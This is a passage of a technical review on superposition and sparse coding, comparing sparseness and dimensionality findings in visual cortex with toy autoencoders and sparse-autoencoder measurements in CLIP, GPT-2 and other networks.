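Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each V1 neuron fires in response to stimuli in one small region of the view, its receptive field, while the surroundings can only strengthen or weaken the response. The monkeys watched movies that simulated what a moving eye sees of a photograph, through a window one to four times as wide as the neuron's receptive field. For a neuron with response $r_i$ to frame $i$ of $n$, the researchers calculated

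$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

which is 0% if the neuron responds equally to all frames and 100% if it responds to only one. The average was 41% when the window covered just the receptive field, and 52%, 61% and 62% for the wider windows. Neurons also became less alike: the average angle between the response vectors of two neurons rose from 51 to 67 degrees. This resembles the competition between elements in Olshausen and Field's algorithm.

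The sparseness is moderate, however. If a neuron fires at one fixed rate on a fraction $p$ of frames and is otherwise silent, $S$ is $1 - p$, so 62% corresponds to activity on 38% of frames. In the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 0.03% of the latents were active on an average token. Some of the sparseness in V1 came from short bursts after each simulated eye movement, and averaging the responses within each fixation lowered the 62% to 45%. In a control with 22 neurons, moving gratings gave about the same sparseness as natural movies, so the sparseness may come from the neurons' general preference for oriented patterns rather than a special match to natural scenes.

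In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser tested whether V1 actively makes its code sparse. They reasoned that if it does, sparseness should increase as a young animal gains visual experience, and they confirmed that sparseness rises during learning in a sparse coding model. In recordings from 15 ferrets watching a movie, at ages from eye opening to adulthood, sparseness fell with age. The rank correlation between age and sparseness was between -0.65 and -0.79 on three measures.

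They also recorded from three rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. Sparseness rose under anaesthesia. It should have fallen, because a sparse code needs competition between neurons, and anaesthesia disrupts the connections within the cortex that could provide it. Anaesthesia also reduced background firing, which by itself can raise two of the three measures of sparseness, but the third also rose, and changes in background firing don't affect it.

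The fall in sparseness seen in ferrets is compatible with sparse coding. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, simulated a network whose neurons adjust their thresholds to keep a target firing rate. When the network started out sparser than its final state, its sparseness fell during training, but its neurons still developed oriented receptive fields like those of macaques. Olshausen and Field's original program did the same when its elements started with small enough values. These simulations of learning don't explain the anaesthesia result, however.

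Berkes and colleagues also found that statistical dependence between their recorded channels grew with age. This may not reflect increasing superposition, because each channel picked up several nearby neurons, so the electrodes themselves mixed the signals. The superposition picture requires only that a network's features be rare, not that the network maximize sparseness.

### How many dimensions the activity fills

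In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) studied how the activity of a large population of neurons varies across images. They recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons at a time in awake mice and showed about 2,800 natural images twice each. They found the principal components of the activity and measured how much of the variance along each one was the same on both showings, which removes most of the noise. The variance of the $n$-th component fell as $1/n$, even after the researchers flattened the images' power spectrum, so the pattern did not simply come from the statistics of photographs.

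A flat spectrum would mean that all dimensions carry equal variance, which is efficient but fragile. To see why, suppose that the stimuli can vary in $d$ ways, and split the response into components that oscillate at different frequencies as the stimulus changes. A slight change of stimulus alters a component of frequency $k$ in proportion to $k$. About $k^d$ components have frequencies up to $k$, so the $n$-th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. If its variance is $n^{-\alpha}$, the total squared change is proportional to

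$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

which is finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Otherwise two nearly identical images could produce very different activity. Natural images vary in a great many ways, so the limit is close to 1. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the code in V1 has about as many dimensions as it can have while remaining smooth.

The exact exponent is in dispute. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2024), Pospisil and Pillow used simulated data to show that noise tilts the estimated components away from the true ones, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. When they reanalysed the mouse data with a corrected method, the early components followed a shallow power law and the later ones a law about 20% steeper than $1/n$. They estimated that ten components carry about 30% of the variance. An exact $1/n$ law would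 also put 30% in the first ten of 10,000 components, so that figure alone does not distinguish the two accounts. They differ on the later components, which carry less variance in the corrected analysis than Stringer and colleagues thought. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 for macaques too, but from only 166 neurons and with the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticize.

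None of these spectra can show whether features are in superposition. The spectrum is flat if 1,000 independent features of equal variance have a neuron each, and also if 10,000 such features lie along directions spread evenly through the same 1,000 dimensions. Principal components measure how the activity's variance is distributed across dimensions, and any number of overlapping features can share those dimensions.

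### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have long known that many neurons respond to combinations of unrelated variables, which they call mixed selectivity. It looks just like polysemanticity, but its best-known explanation is almost the reverse of superposition. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013), a study of the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, argues that mixing increases the number of dimensions that neural activity fills.

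Suppose one neuron encodes a variable $a$ and another encodes a variable $b$, each 0 or 1. The four possible combinations lie in a plane, and no weighted sum of the two responses can separate the combinations where exactly one variable is 1 from the other two. Adding a third neuron that responds to $a + b$ doesn't help, because its response is already a weighted sum of the first two. If the third neuron responds to the product $ab$ instead, the four points no longer lie in a plane, and the weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. This nonlinear mixing represents two variables in three dimensions, whereas in superposition neurons mix features linearly because there are fewer dimensions than features.

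A neuron that responds to two things could be doing either, so recordings of single neurons can't show which. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Fusi and Paninski analysed more than 40 cortical regions of mice performing a decision task. Neurons seldom fell into distinct functional types, and the activity had many dimensions throughout. This fits the account of Rigotti and colleagues well, but the study doesn't count features, so their number can't be compared with the number of dimensions.

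### Looking for features across neurons

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues made the most direct comparison between brains and vision networks. They searched for directions in activity space that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They scored each direction by taking the five images with the strongest responses along it and averaging the similarity between them, as measured by another image network. These similarity measurements matched human judgments reasonably well for the early layers of an image classifier.

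To find candidate directions they used K-means, which sorts images into clusters with similar activations and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. In an early layer of ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, the cluster directions scored higher than the 256 neurons. They also beat the directions from principal components, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. The same method gave similar results on three sets of brain recordings:

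- 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects, with 1,379 images of faces and objects
- 159 neurons in a macaque face area, with 2,100 images of human and monkey faces
- brain scans of eight people, who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 natural images

Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain might use superposition. Their results are consistent with that, but I think they show something weaker. The main comparison in ResNet50 used 256 directions for 256 neurons, so it could not show that features outnumber dimensions. Rotating an orthogonal code would also make some mixed directions clearer than the neurons. The score favours clusters too, because images near a cluster centre have similar activations across all neurons, whereas images that excite one neuron may be alike only in how strongly they activate that neuron. If similar images produce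 similar activations, clusters will tend to score higher, which may be why untrained networks showed the same gap between clusters and neurons.

Brain data raise two further problems. First, a cluster direction pools many noisy neurons, which can make a signal clearer without separating any features. Pospisil and Pillow found that the leading components in mouse V1 were more reliable than the most reliable single neurons. Second, each unit of a brain scan is a small cube of tissue containing a very large number of neurons, so the scanner mixes their signals before any analysis.

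Higgins and colleagues (2021), who first analysed the face recordings, had reached a different conclusion. They found single neurons that matched separate, interpretable factors of face images, as learned by an artificial network. Klindt and colleagues confirmed that networks with better-separated factors matched the neurons better, but their cluster directions matched still better on average. Some neurons in this area may therefore correspond closely to single features while others do not, much as Gurnee and colleagues found in language models.

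Later work has applied sparse autoencoders to neural recordings, though indirectly. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes one placed inside POYO+, a transformer that takes recordings from visual cortex and predicts, for example, an animal's running speed and pupil position. The autoencoder's latents describe the transformer's activations, so they may pick out patterns that are useful for the transformer's predictions but that the animal's brain does not itself use.

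### Neurons that recur across brains

If brains packed features into neurons arbitrarily, each brain would mix them differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this would affect comparisons between brains or networks. When two systems represent the same $n$ features with $m$ neurons each, along independent random directions, standard measures of how similarly they respond to the same inputs give about $m/(m+n)$. With ten times as many features as neurons, this is 0.09, even though both systems represent the same features. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less.

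Liu and colleagues acknowledge the main counter-evidence, which is that some kinds of tuning recur across individuals and species, from the complex cells of V1 to cells that respond to faces. Random mixtures would not repeatedly produce the same cell types. Superposition still could if similar development or visual experience led each brain to the same mixtures, so the evidence counts most strongly against the version of superposition in which the mixtures are random.

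*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the human "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a famous example of a dedicated neuron, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The two actresses are closely associated, so one broader feature could explain both responses. By contrast, a neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which have no such association.

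Dedicated neurons in the cortex are little reason to expect them in an artificial vision network. Elhage and colleagues note that the energy used in firing may push brains towards sparse codes in which single neurons stand for features. Standard training does not penalise a network for its activations. Artificial networks also have much less room for dedicated neurons. V1 has over a hundred neurons for every fibre of the optic nerve, whereas a common vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which is 768 numbers, and represents each patch with a vector of 768 numbers. That vector later has to hold information from the rest of the image as well.

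Image classifiers and the visual cortex resemble each other more closely in what they detect. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues note that image classifiers develop detectors for colour contrast, oriented edges and spots on a contrasting background, much like those in the visual cortex. This supports the idea that natural images lead different systems to learn similar features. But how tightly a network packs those features depends on its width and training, so researchers have to measure it in the network itself.

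## How correlations between features change their arrangement

The toy examples so far mostly left out correlations between features. But a page that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a photograph of a fork probably includes a plate. These correlations should affect how features are packed, because features interfere only when they are active together. If two features are nearly always active together, each is evidence for the other, and an overlap between their directions may help.

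### Signal plus interference

For one feature, the toy network's output can be written as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, $I_i$. Whether the interference does harm depends on how it varies with the feature itself:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, I_i) = \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,f_j)$$

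If the features are uncorrelated, every covariance on the right is zero. The interference is then uninformative about feature $i$ whatever directions the features have, and the network can only limit it or filter it out. If the features are correlated, the sum is positive as long as features that occur together have directions with positive dot products. The interference then tends to be high when feature $i$ is present, which raises the readout when it should be high.

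The earlier pair of features in one dimension shows how often two features must occur together for a shared direction to be better than opposite ones. Each feature is still present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, but both are now present together on a fraction $q$ instead of $p^2$. Opposite directions then give an expected squared error of $2q$. If the features instead share a direction, with weights of $1/\sqrt2$, each readout is $(f_1+f_2)/2$. This is correct when both features are present or both are absent. When only one is present, both readouts are 0.5, which makes the expected squared error over all inputs $p-q$. The shared direction therefore gives a lower error when $q > p/3$, that is, when more than a third of the inputs containing one feature also contain the other. It also needs smaller weights, since their squares add up to 1 rather than 2.

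Prieto and colleagues work out the general case. Suppose $d$ features, measured from their averages, vary so much in step that all their combinations lie in a space of only $m$ dimensions. The best linear autoencoder projects onto that space and reconstructs every feature exactly, so

$$I_i = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,f_i$$

The interference is then exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own weights leave out. Real data fit into $m$ dimensions only approximately. The variance outside those dimensions produces errors, which a ReLU and a negative bias can partly suppress.

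Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, penalizes the two strategies differently. A projection onto $m$ dimensions has squared weights that sum to $m$. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to about $d$. For 10,000 features in 800 dimensions, the sum is 800 for the projection and up to 10,000 for the ReLU strategy. Narrow layers and weight decay should therefore both favour arrangements that exploit correlations.

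Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature to within a stated tolerance, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. They first compared the two on artificial data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months, in which neighbours tended to occur together. Below six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU placed the features in a circle, as a linear one did. From six to ten dimensions, it stored them in opposite pairs instead; six is the fewest dimensions that can hold 12 features this way. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension, and the weights no longer reflected the correlations.

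### Ten thousand words

For a test on real text, Prieto and colleagues split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in each block, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They trained the toy model's autoencoder to compress each list into $m$ numbers and reconstruct it. The advantage over studying a language model is that the researchers know the true features, which are the words.

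With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights. The clusters appear in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, t-SNE and PaCMAP, which favour keeping neighbours together and can exaggerate grouping.

Single words give better evidence. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages it recovered more than half of the word's variance, and in 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar surroundings appeared without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the interference and kept the output low. The readout for "Beatles" partly measures whether the passage is about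 the band, not just whether it contains the word.

Prieto and colleagues also counted the words in linear and non-linear superposition in a model with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5 for recovery. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition, which presumably leaves about 5,400 that neither kind of decoder recovered well. The 522 are weaker evidence for helpful interference than they look, because two uncorrelated features can share a dimension and still let a linear decoder recover half of each one's variance. Up to 1,600 uncorrelated words could therefore pass this test in 800 dimensions. Some frequent words may also have directions nearly at right angles to the rest. For example, as the autoencoder widened, the months became almost orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in an ordered pattern.

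A network can also arrange features meaningfully while storing little about each one. Words for which the autoencoder recovered less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by topic.

Longer blocks of text contained more active words, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. Some apparent differences between modalities may therefore come from differences in how much input one activation covers.

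The main patterns reappeared with a second text collection, OpenWebText, and in a small transformer. The transformer was trained to predict which words had appeared so far, which is itself a bag of words, so this result is only weak evidence about models trained to predict the next word.

### The circle of months

Earlier work found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. This seemed to conflict with the idea that each feature is one direction, because a circle suggests a single two-dimensional "month" feature. In the WikiText blocks, January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the word counts alone gives a circle, and so do the directions the autoencoder learned. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", but when all 12 months are present,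 their contributions nearly cancel.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the shape is a circle. Suppose that the association between months $i$ and $j$ depends only on the number of months between them, $C(i-j)$. Then for any whole number $k$,

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\,e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}kj/12} = \hat C(k)\,e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}ki/12}$$

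where the upright $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. A wave around the calendar is therefore an eigenvector of the table of associations, and $\hat C(k)$ is its eigenvalue. When association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. Its cosine and sine give each month two coordinates, which together trace a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models both matched these predictions well.

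Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics. The circle survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The months therefore need not help to reconstruct each other directly for the circle to form, as long as other words also depend on the time of year.

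*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might, from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because they are related, like the days of the week. A method that breaks activations into separate directions usefully removes incidental interference, but it also discards information about structural interference.

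### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain every circular arrangement of features. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranges the numbers in circles even if every pair appears only once in the data, so that no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues account for this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, that a linear readout can recover. If a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle because it computes with them, plotting its activations along those two directions gives a circle, with or without superposition.

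They also trained a small network to identify the direction from one US city to another, with eight possible answers, using the 1,000 largest cities. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions that carried coordinates, and replacing everything else with its average, lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing those directions instead lowered it to 22%. The network therefore uses the coordinates in its computation.

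The difference matters for the linear representation hypothesis, under which doubling a feature's value should mean more of the same thing. But doubling the cosine of an angle gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number that isn't the cosine of any angle.

Vision and audio involve many continuous quantities, such as an object's position and pose, the direction of light, and the pitch of a sung note. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) models time as a line, space as a plane or sphere, and colour as a cylinder or cube, in contrast to concepts that are either present or absent. A continuous quantity can need more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. Fel and colleagues point out that a circle has one angle but needs two directions to represent it.

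A continuous quantity may also be present all the time. Every photograph has some overall brightness, so the usual argument for packing features together, which depends on features being rare, doesn't apply to brightness. But the orientation of a curve has a value only where there is a curve. It is both continuous and rare, so a network could still store many such features in superposition.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart in a trained network. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a geometric pattern matches the features' co-activation. That works for modular addition, where there are no correlations to match. It works less well for edges, because an edge at 40 degrees often continues as one at 45, so a value code and correlated presence features would both put the two close together. Even the months are ambiguous, since the hidden variable behind their correlations, the time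 of year, is itself continuous.

### Frequent and rare features

How often a feature occurs also affects its place in the arrangement. *Emergent phases of superposition* compares the error from storing a feature with the error from leaving it out. Leaving it out adds an error of roughly the feature's variance, which is nearly proportional to how often it occurs. Storing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with width. The two errors are equal at a width of roughly $E \ln(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, this width is 265, up to a constant factor.

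As a network widens, it represents the most frequent features first, and these get a larger share of the dimensions and less interference. It represents rare features last, which increases the width needed to store all the features. This fits the 522 frequent words above, but the theory assumes that features are independent. In its main example, frequency also falls as rank to the power of −0.2, much more slowly than in Zipf's law, where the power is about −1.

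*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses the steeper power, motivated by Zipf's law. In its toy model, less weight decay gives stronger superposition. This is compatible with the finding that weight decay brings back clusters of related words, because a network can keep its weights small by having correlated features share directions, whereas with independent features it can only drop some of them. The paper also found that when superposition is strong, loss falls as a power law in width for many frequency distributions, but when superposition is weak, this happens only if the frequencies themselves follow a power law.

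Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, explicitly designed their data to mimic natural language. They found that under superposition, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, whatever the frequencies. However, they fixed the feature directions at random instead of training them, so the result does not show how frequency affects the arrangement. None of these models uses statistics measured from images or sound.

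### The nearest tests on images and music

No one appears to have published a version of the bag-of-words experiment for images or audio. An image version would be easy to build by using object labels in place of words, although the labels would record only which objects are present, not their pose or lighting.

The closest work on images is Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues' *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They first trained toy classifiers to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence, using two dimensions. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement of class directions varied between random starts. When classes came in correlated pairs, the directions within each pair ended up at right angles. When correlations extended across all the classes, nearly every run gave the same arrangement.

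Correlated classes therefore moved apart in the classifier, whereas correlated words moved together in the autoencoder. The training objective probably explains the difference. A classifier has to compare classes that are active at once, so overlap between them causes mistakes. An autoencoder can use one word to help reconstruct another.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on four sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. The pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across random starts, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. "Cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. With ten classes in two dimensions, the average overlap size was 0.61, the same as for ten evenly spaced directions. The data may therefore mainly determine which classes are neighbours. Each photograph has only one label, so the order of the classes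 must come from visual similarity rather than co-occurrence.

*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) counts how often objects appear together in three image collections. The researchers then showed image networks single objects cut out from their backgrounds, so any information about what usually appears with an object had to come from training. They report that the projection head, a small network that sits on top of the main one during training, captures these statistics. Researchers usually discard the projection head afterwards, so the result is less informative about the layers they go on to use.

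*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) analysed 371 Bach chorales as sequences of chord names. How often two of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other depends mostly on their musical relation and little on the key. Averaging the associations over equivalent pairs preserved 82% of their variation. From this symmetry, the researchers predicted that the chords should lie around the circle of fifths, the standard diagram of related keys, and the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, showed the same circle, but this was an easier test because the prediction came from the network's own activations rather than from chord counts. The mechanism clearly isn't limited to words, but chord names, like words, are symbols that people have already separated out.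 A network that processes recordings doesn't receive its input in that form.

### Predictions for text, images and sound

What follows are predictions from the statistics of each kind of data, not findings. They assume networks of similar width and similar objectives.

In text, most word-like features should be either present or absent, and some should occur far more often than others. Frequent features should be easy to detect with a linear probe, while rare ones should depend more on non-linear filtering. Features should cluster by topic more strongly in layers that have gathered context, because two words can't occur in the same position but can easily occur in the same paragraph.

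Image networks should devote more of their dimensions to continuous quantities, and the quantities present in every image should interfere little with other features. Rare objects could still be in superposition. Uneven frequencies also occur outside text. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues found a Zipf-like law in the tokens of learned image codecs. Objects that share scenes should have overlapping directions if predicting one from another helps the network. This last prediction is the least certain, because co-activation is only weakly linked to geometry in the image network DINOv2.

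Sound should produce especially strong correlations within a source, because the partials of a sung or bowed note occur together at multiples of its pitch. A network can represent them with far fewer dimensions than there are partials, either in linear superposition or as a value code for pitch. Sound labels also overlap. In *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual model often predicts "playing drum kit" and "playing bass drum" together, and both can be correct. Independent sources, such as a dog barking over music, should behave more like rare, unrelated features. Speech may fall between the two, because its pitch and loudness vary continuously but its words are as discrete as in text.

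## How many features are active and how many are stored

The first two of the five claims are that few features are active at once and that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have published figures on both for networks trained on images, text, time series and other data. The figures differ widely, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers measured them.

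### Active latents in CLIP and GPT-2

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, made the most direct comparison between an image network and a language model. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. The version they used cuts a photograph into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and adds a CLS token, which ends up summarizing the whole image. They mainly wanted to steer the image network, but they also counted active latents, using SAEs with 49,152 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

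On image patches, L0, the number of features active at once, was between 300 and 700. It averaged between 20 and 50 in sparse autoencoders that another group had trained on GPT-2. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the vision network and GPT-2 process information in fundamentally different ways.

Unlike the patches, the CLS token had an L0 close to GPT-2's in the early layers, which rose around layers 6 and 7. Any summary token would be expected to show this pattern, because CLS starts as the same vector for every image and gains information about the image only through successive layers. Its sparsity in the early layers is therefore weak evidence about image features.

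In every layer, patches near the centre of the image had a higher L0 than those at the edges. All the patches went through the same network and SAE, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with GPT-2. The difference fits the idea that L0 partly reflects content, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

### What L0 depends on

An appendix by Joseph and colleagues shows how strongly L0 depends on the settings. It covers SAEs trained on the output of CLIP's feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. This output also has 768 dimensions.

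| Layer | L1 penalty | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 57 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 598 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 294 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 1,939 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 417 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 1,978 | 98% |

Making the penalty ten times weaker raised L0 by a factor of five to ten. At the stronger penalty, layer 3 needed seven times as many active latents as layer 0 and still explained less of the variance, so a looser penalty can't account for its higher L0.

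The SAEs with values near 2,000 do not give sparse descriptions in any useful sense. Only 768 suitable directions are needed to write any vector of 768 numbers exactly, and these SAEs used more than twice as many.

Even the same penalty means different things in different networks. Suppose that every activation in a network were $c$ times as large. Leaving out the biases, the SAE's loss for a code scaled up by the same factor would be

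$$\lVert ch - W_{\text{dec}}\,cz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert cz \rVert_1 = c^2\Big(\lVert h - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert z \rVert_1\Big)$$

Multiplying the activations by $c$ thus has the same effect on the best code as dividing the penalty by $c$. If a network's activations were ten times as large, its L0 would be the same as if the penalty were ten times weaker. For the same reason, a patch with an unusually long activation vector tends to activate more latents. Joseph and colleagues found that L0 varied widely between patches and linked this to high-norm patches.

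The number of active features (L0) also depends on the width of the dictionary. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs on a small forecasting network and kept the penalty fixed while making the dictionary eight times as wide. On one dataset, L0 rose from 4.5 to 9.3.

Joseph and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. With 64 latents active, these explained 68% to 83% of the variance in CLIP's residual stream, depending on the layer. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Judging by these SAEs, CLIP's image network could well be sparser than Claude 3 Sonnet. DINOv2, another image network, seems sparser still, since a dictionary of 32,000 latents explains over 88% of its variance with 8 active.

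Holding the explained variance constant doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how unequal the features are. For example, an activation could be made up of 100 features along orthogonal directions. If all of them have the same size, explaining 80% of the squared length takes 80 latents. If the second is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on, it takes only three, even though 100 features are still active.

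An SAE with very few active latents may also merge features. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents become mixtures of correlated features when L0 is set too low, and that many commonly used dictionaries have this problem. Setting L0 too high also produces poor mixtures. An L0 of 8 could therefore mean that each patch has eight features or that each latent represents several features.

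### Could 500 features be active at once?

The high counts for CLIP raise a difficulty for the superposition picture. The earlier estimate for random directions puts the interference on an absent feature at 0.63 of a feature's size with 300 active features and 0.95 with 700, so a linear readout could hardly tell absent features from present ones. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation would struggle too. It needs roughly $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions, which is about 1,500 for 300 active features out of 49,152, or twice what the layer has.

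For 64 active features, the interference is 0.29 and $K\log(N/K)$ is 425. So the code for CLIP's patches could work in superposition according to one set of SAEs, but probably couldn't according to another set trained on the same network.

The simplest explanation is that the 300 to 700 active latents represent fewer separate features. An SAE may need many latents to approximate one continuous quantity or a component present in every image. The active features may also be correlated, in which case their interference is partly helpful and the calculation overestimates the harm.

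### The amount of input behind an activation

A patch and a token also contain very different amounts of input. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 numbers. It has the area of four of Olshausen and Field's patches, so about 100 edge-like elements would be active on it, using the earlier rough estimate of 25 for each of their patches.

Before GPT-2's first layer, the activation is the sum of a vector for the token, which comes from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a vector for its position. A dictionary with one latent for every token and one for every position would reconstruct this activation perfectly with an L0 of 2. Later layers add context, so the sparsity of the input doesn't explain the L0 of 20 to 50 deeper in the network. But language starts from a far sparser description than images do.

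The difference depends on patch size, because larger patches contain more edges. A fair test would vary the patch size in otherwise identical image networks and measure how L0 changes.

### What a matched comparison needs

To find out whether images produce denser activations than text, researchers would need to hold several things fixed:

- the type of SAE, the ratio of latents to dimensions and the amount of training
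- the scale of the activations, unless the SAE uses a TopK rule
- the place in the network, such as the residual stream halfway through
- the amount of input behind each activation, or at least a range of patch sizes

They should then plot reconstruction quality against L0 for both networks. Quality should include the share of the performance lost by removing the layer's output that the reconstructions restore. Explained variance alone is a poor guide because a small component can matter a lot to the output. It also reveals little about whether the latents are right. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions, although recovery was almost complete on data from another generator.

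It would also help to train an identical SAE on a control without sparse structure, such as random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the network's activations. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, a handful of latents will reconstruct these vectors well too. Good reconstruction of the real activations would therefore be evidence of sparse features only to the extent that it is better than reconstruction of the random vectors.

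No published comparison of images and text seems to meet all these conditions. Joseph and colleagues found that their CLIP SAEs used more latents than one set of GPT-2 SAEs, but it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the images.

### Why the number of latents is not the number of features

The DINOv2 dictionary has about 42 latents for every dimension, and Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries have 64. The researchers chose these ratios before training, so the ratios don't measure how many features the networks store per dimension.

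Counting only the latents that fire doesn't work either. It excludes the unused latents, which make up most of some dictionaries, but an SAE can use extra latents even when there are no more features to find. Shi and colleagues cite an example by Makelov and colleagues, whose data consisted of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with one true feature for each cloud. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still scored better than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalties, on the combination of reconstruction error and sparsity that SAEs minimise.

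Something similar may happen in language models. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With about four active units per direction, this SAE explained 55% of the directions' variance, which suggests that many of the latents are combinations of simpler parts. But larger dictionaries can also capture information that smaller ones miss. When Leask and colleagues gave a smaller dictionary the latents from a larger one that were least similar to its own, its reconstruction error fell by about 10%.

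A real count has to start from a list of features. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree of a layer as the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They found no reported packing degree for any trained network in their survey, whatever the type of data.

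A lower bound on the number of stored features is easy to work out at the input of a language model. GPT-2's smallest version represents about 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions. Each token has a different vector, so a decoder that looks up the nearest vector always recovers the right token, which gives about 65 recoverable features per dimension. This is the easiest case, because exactly one token is present at a time, and it doesn't show how many features the middle layers store. The output is more demanding, since the model has to score all 50,000 tokens from the same 768 dimensions.

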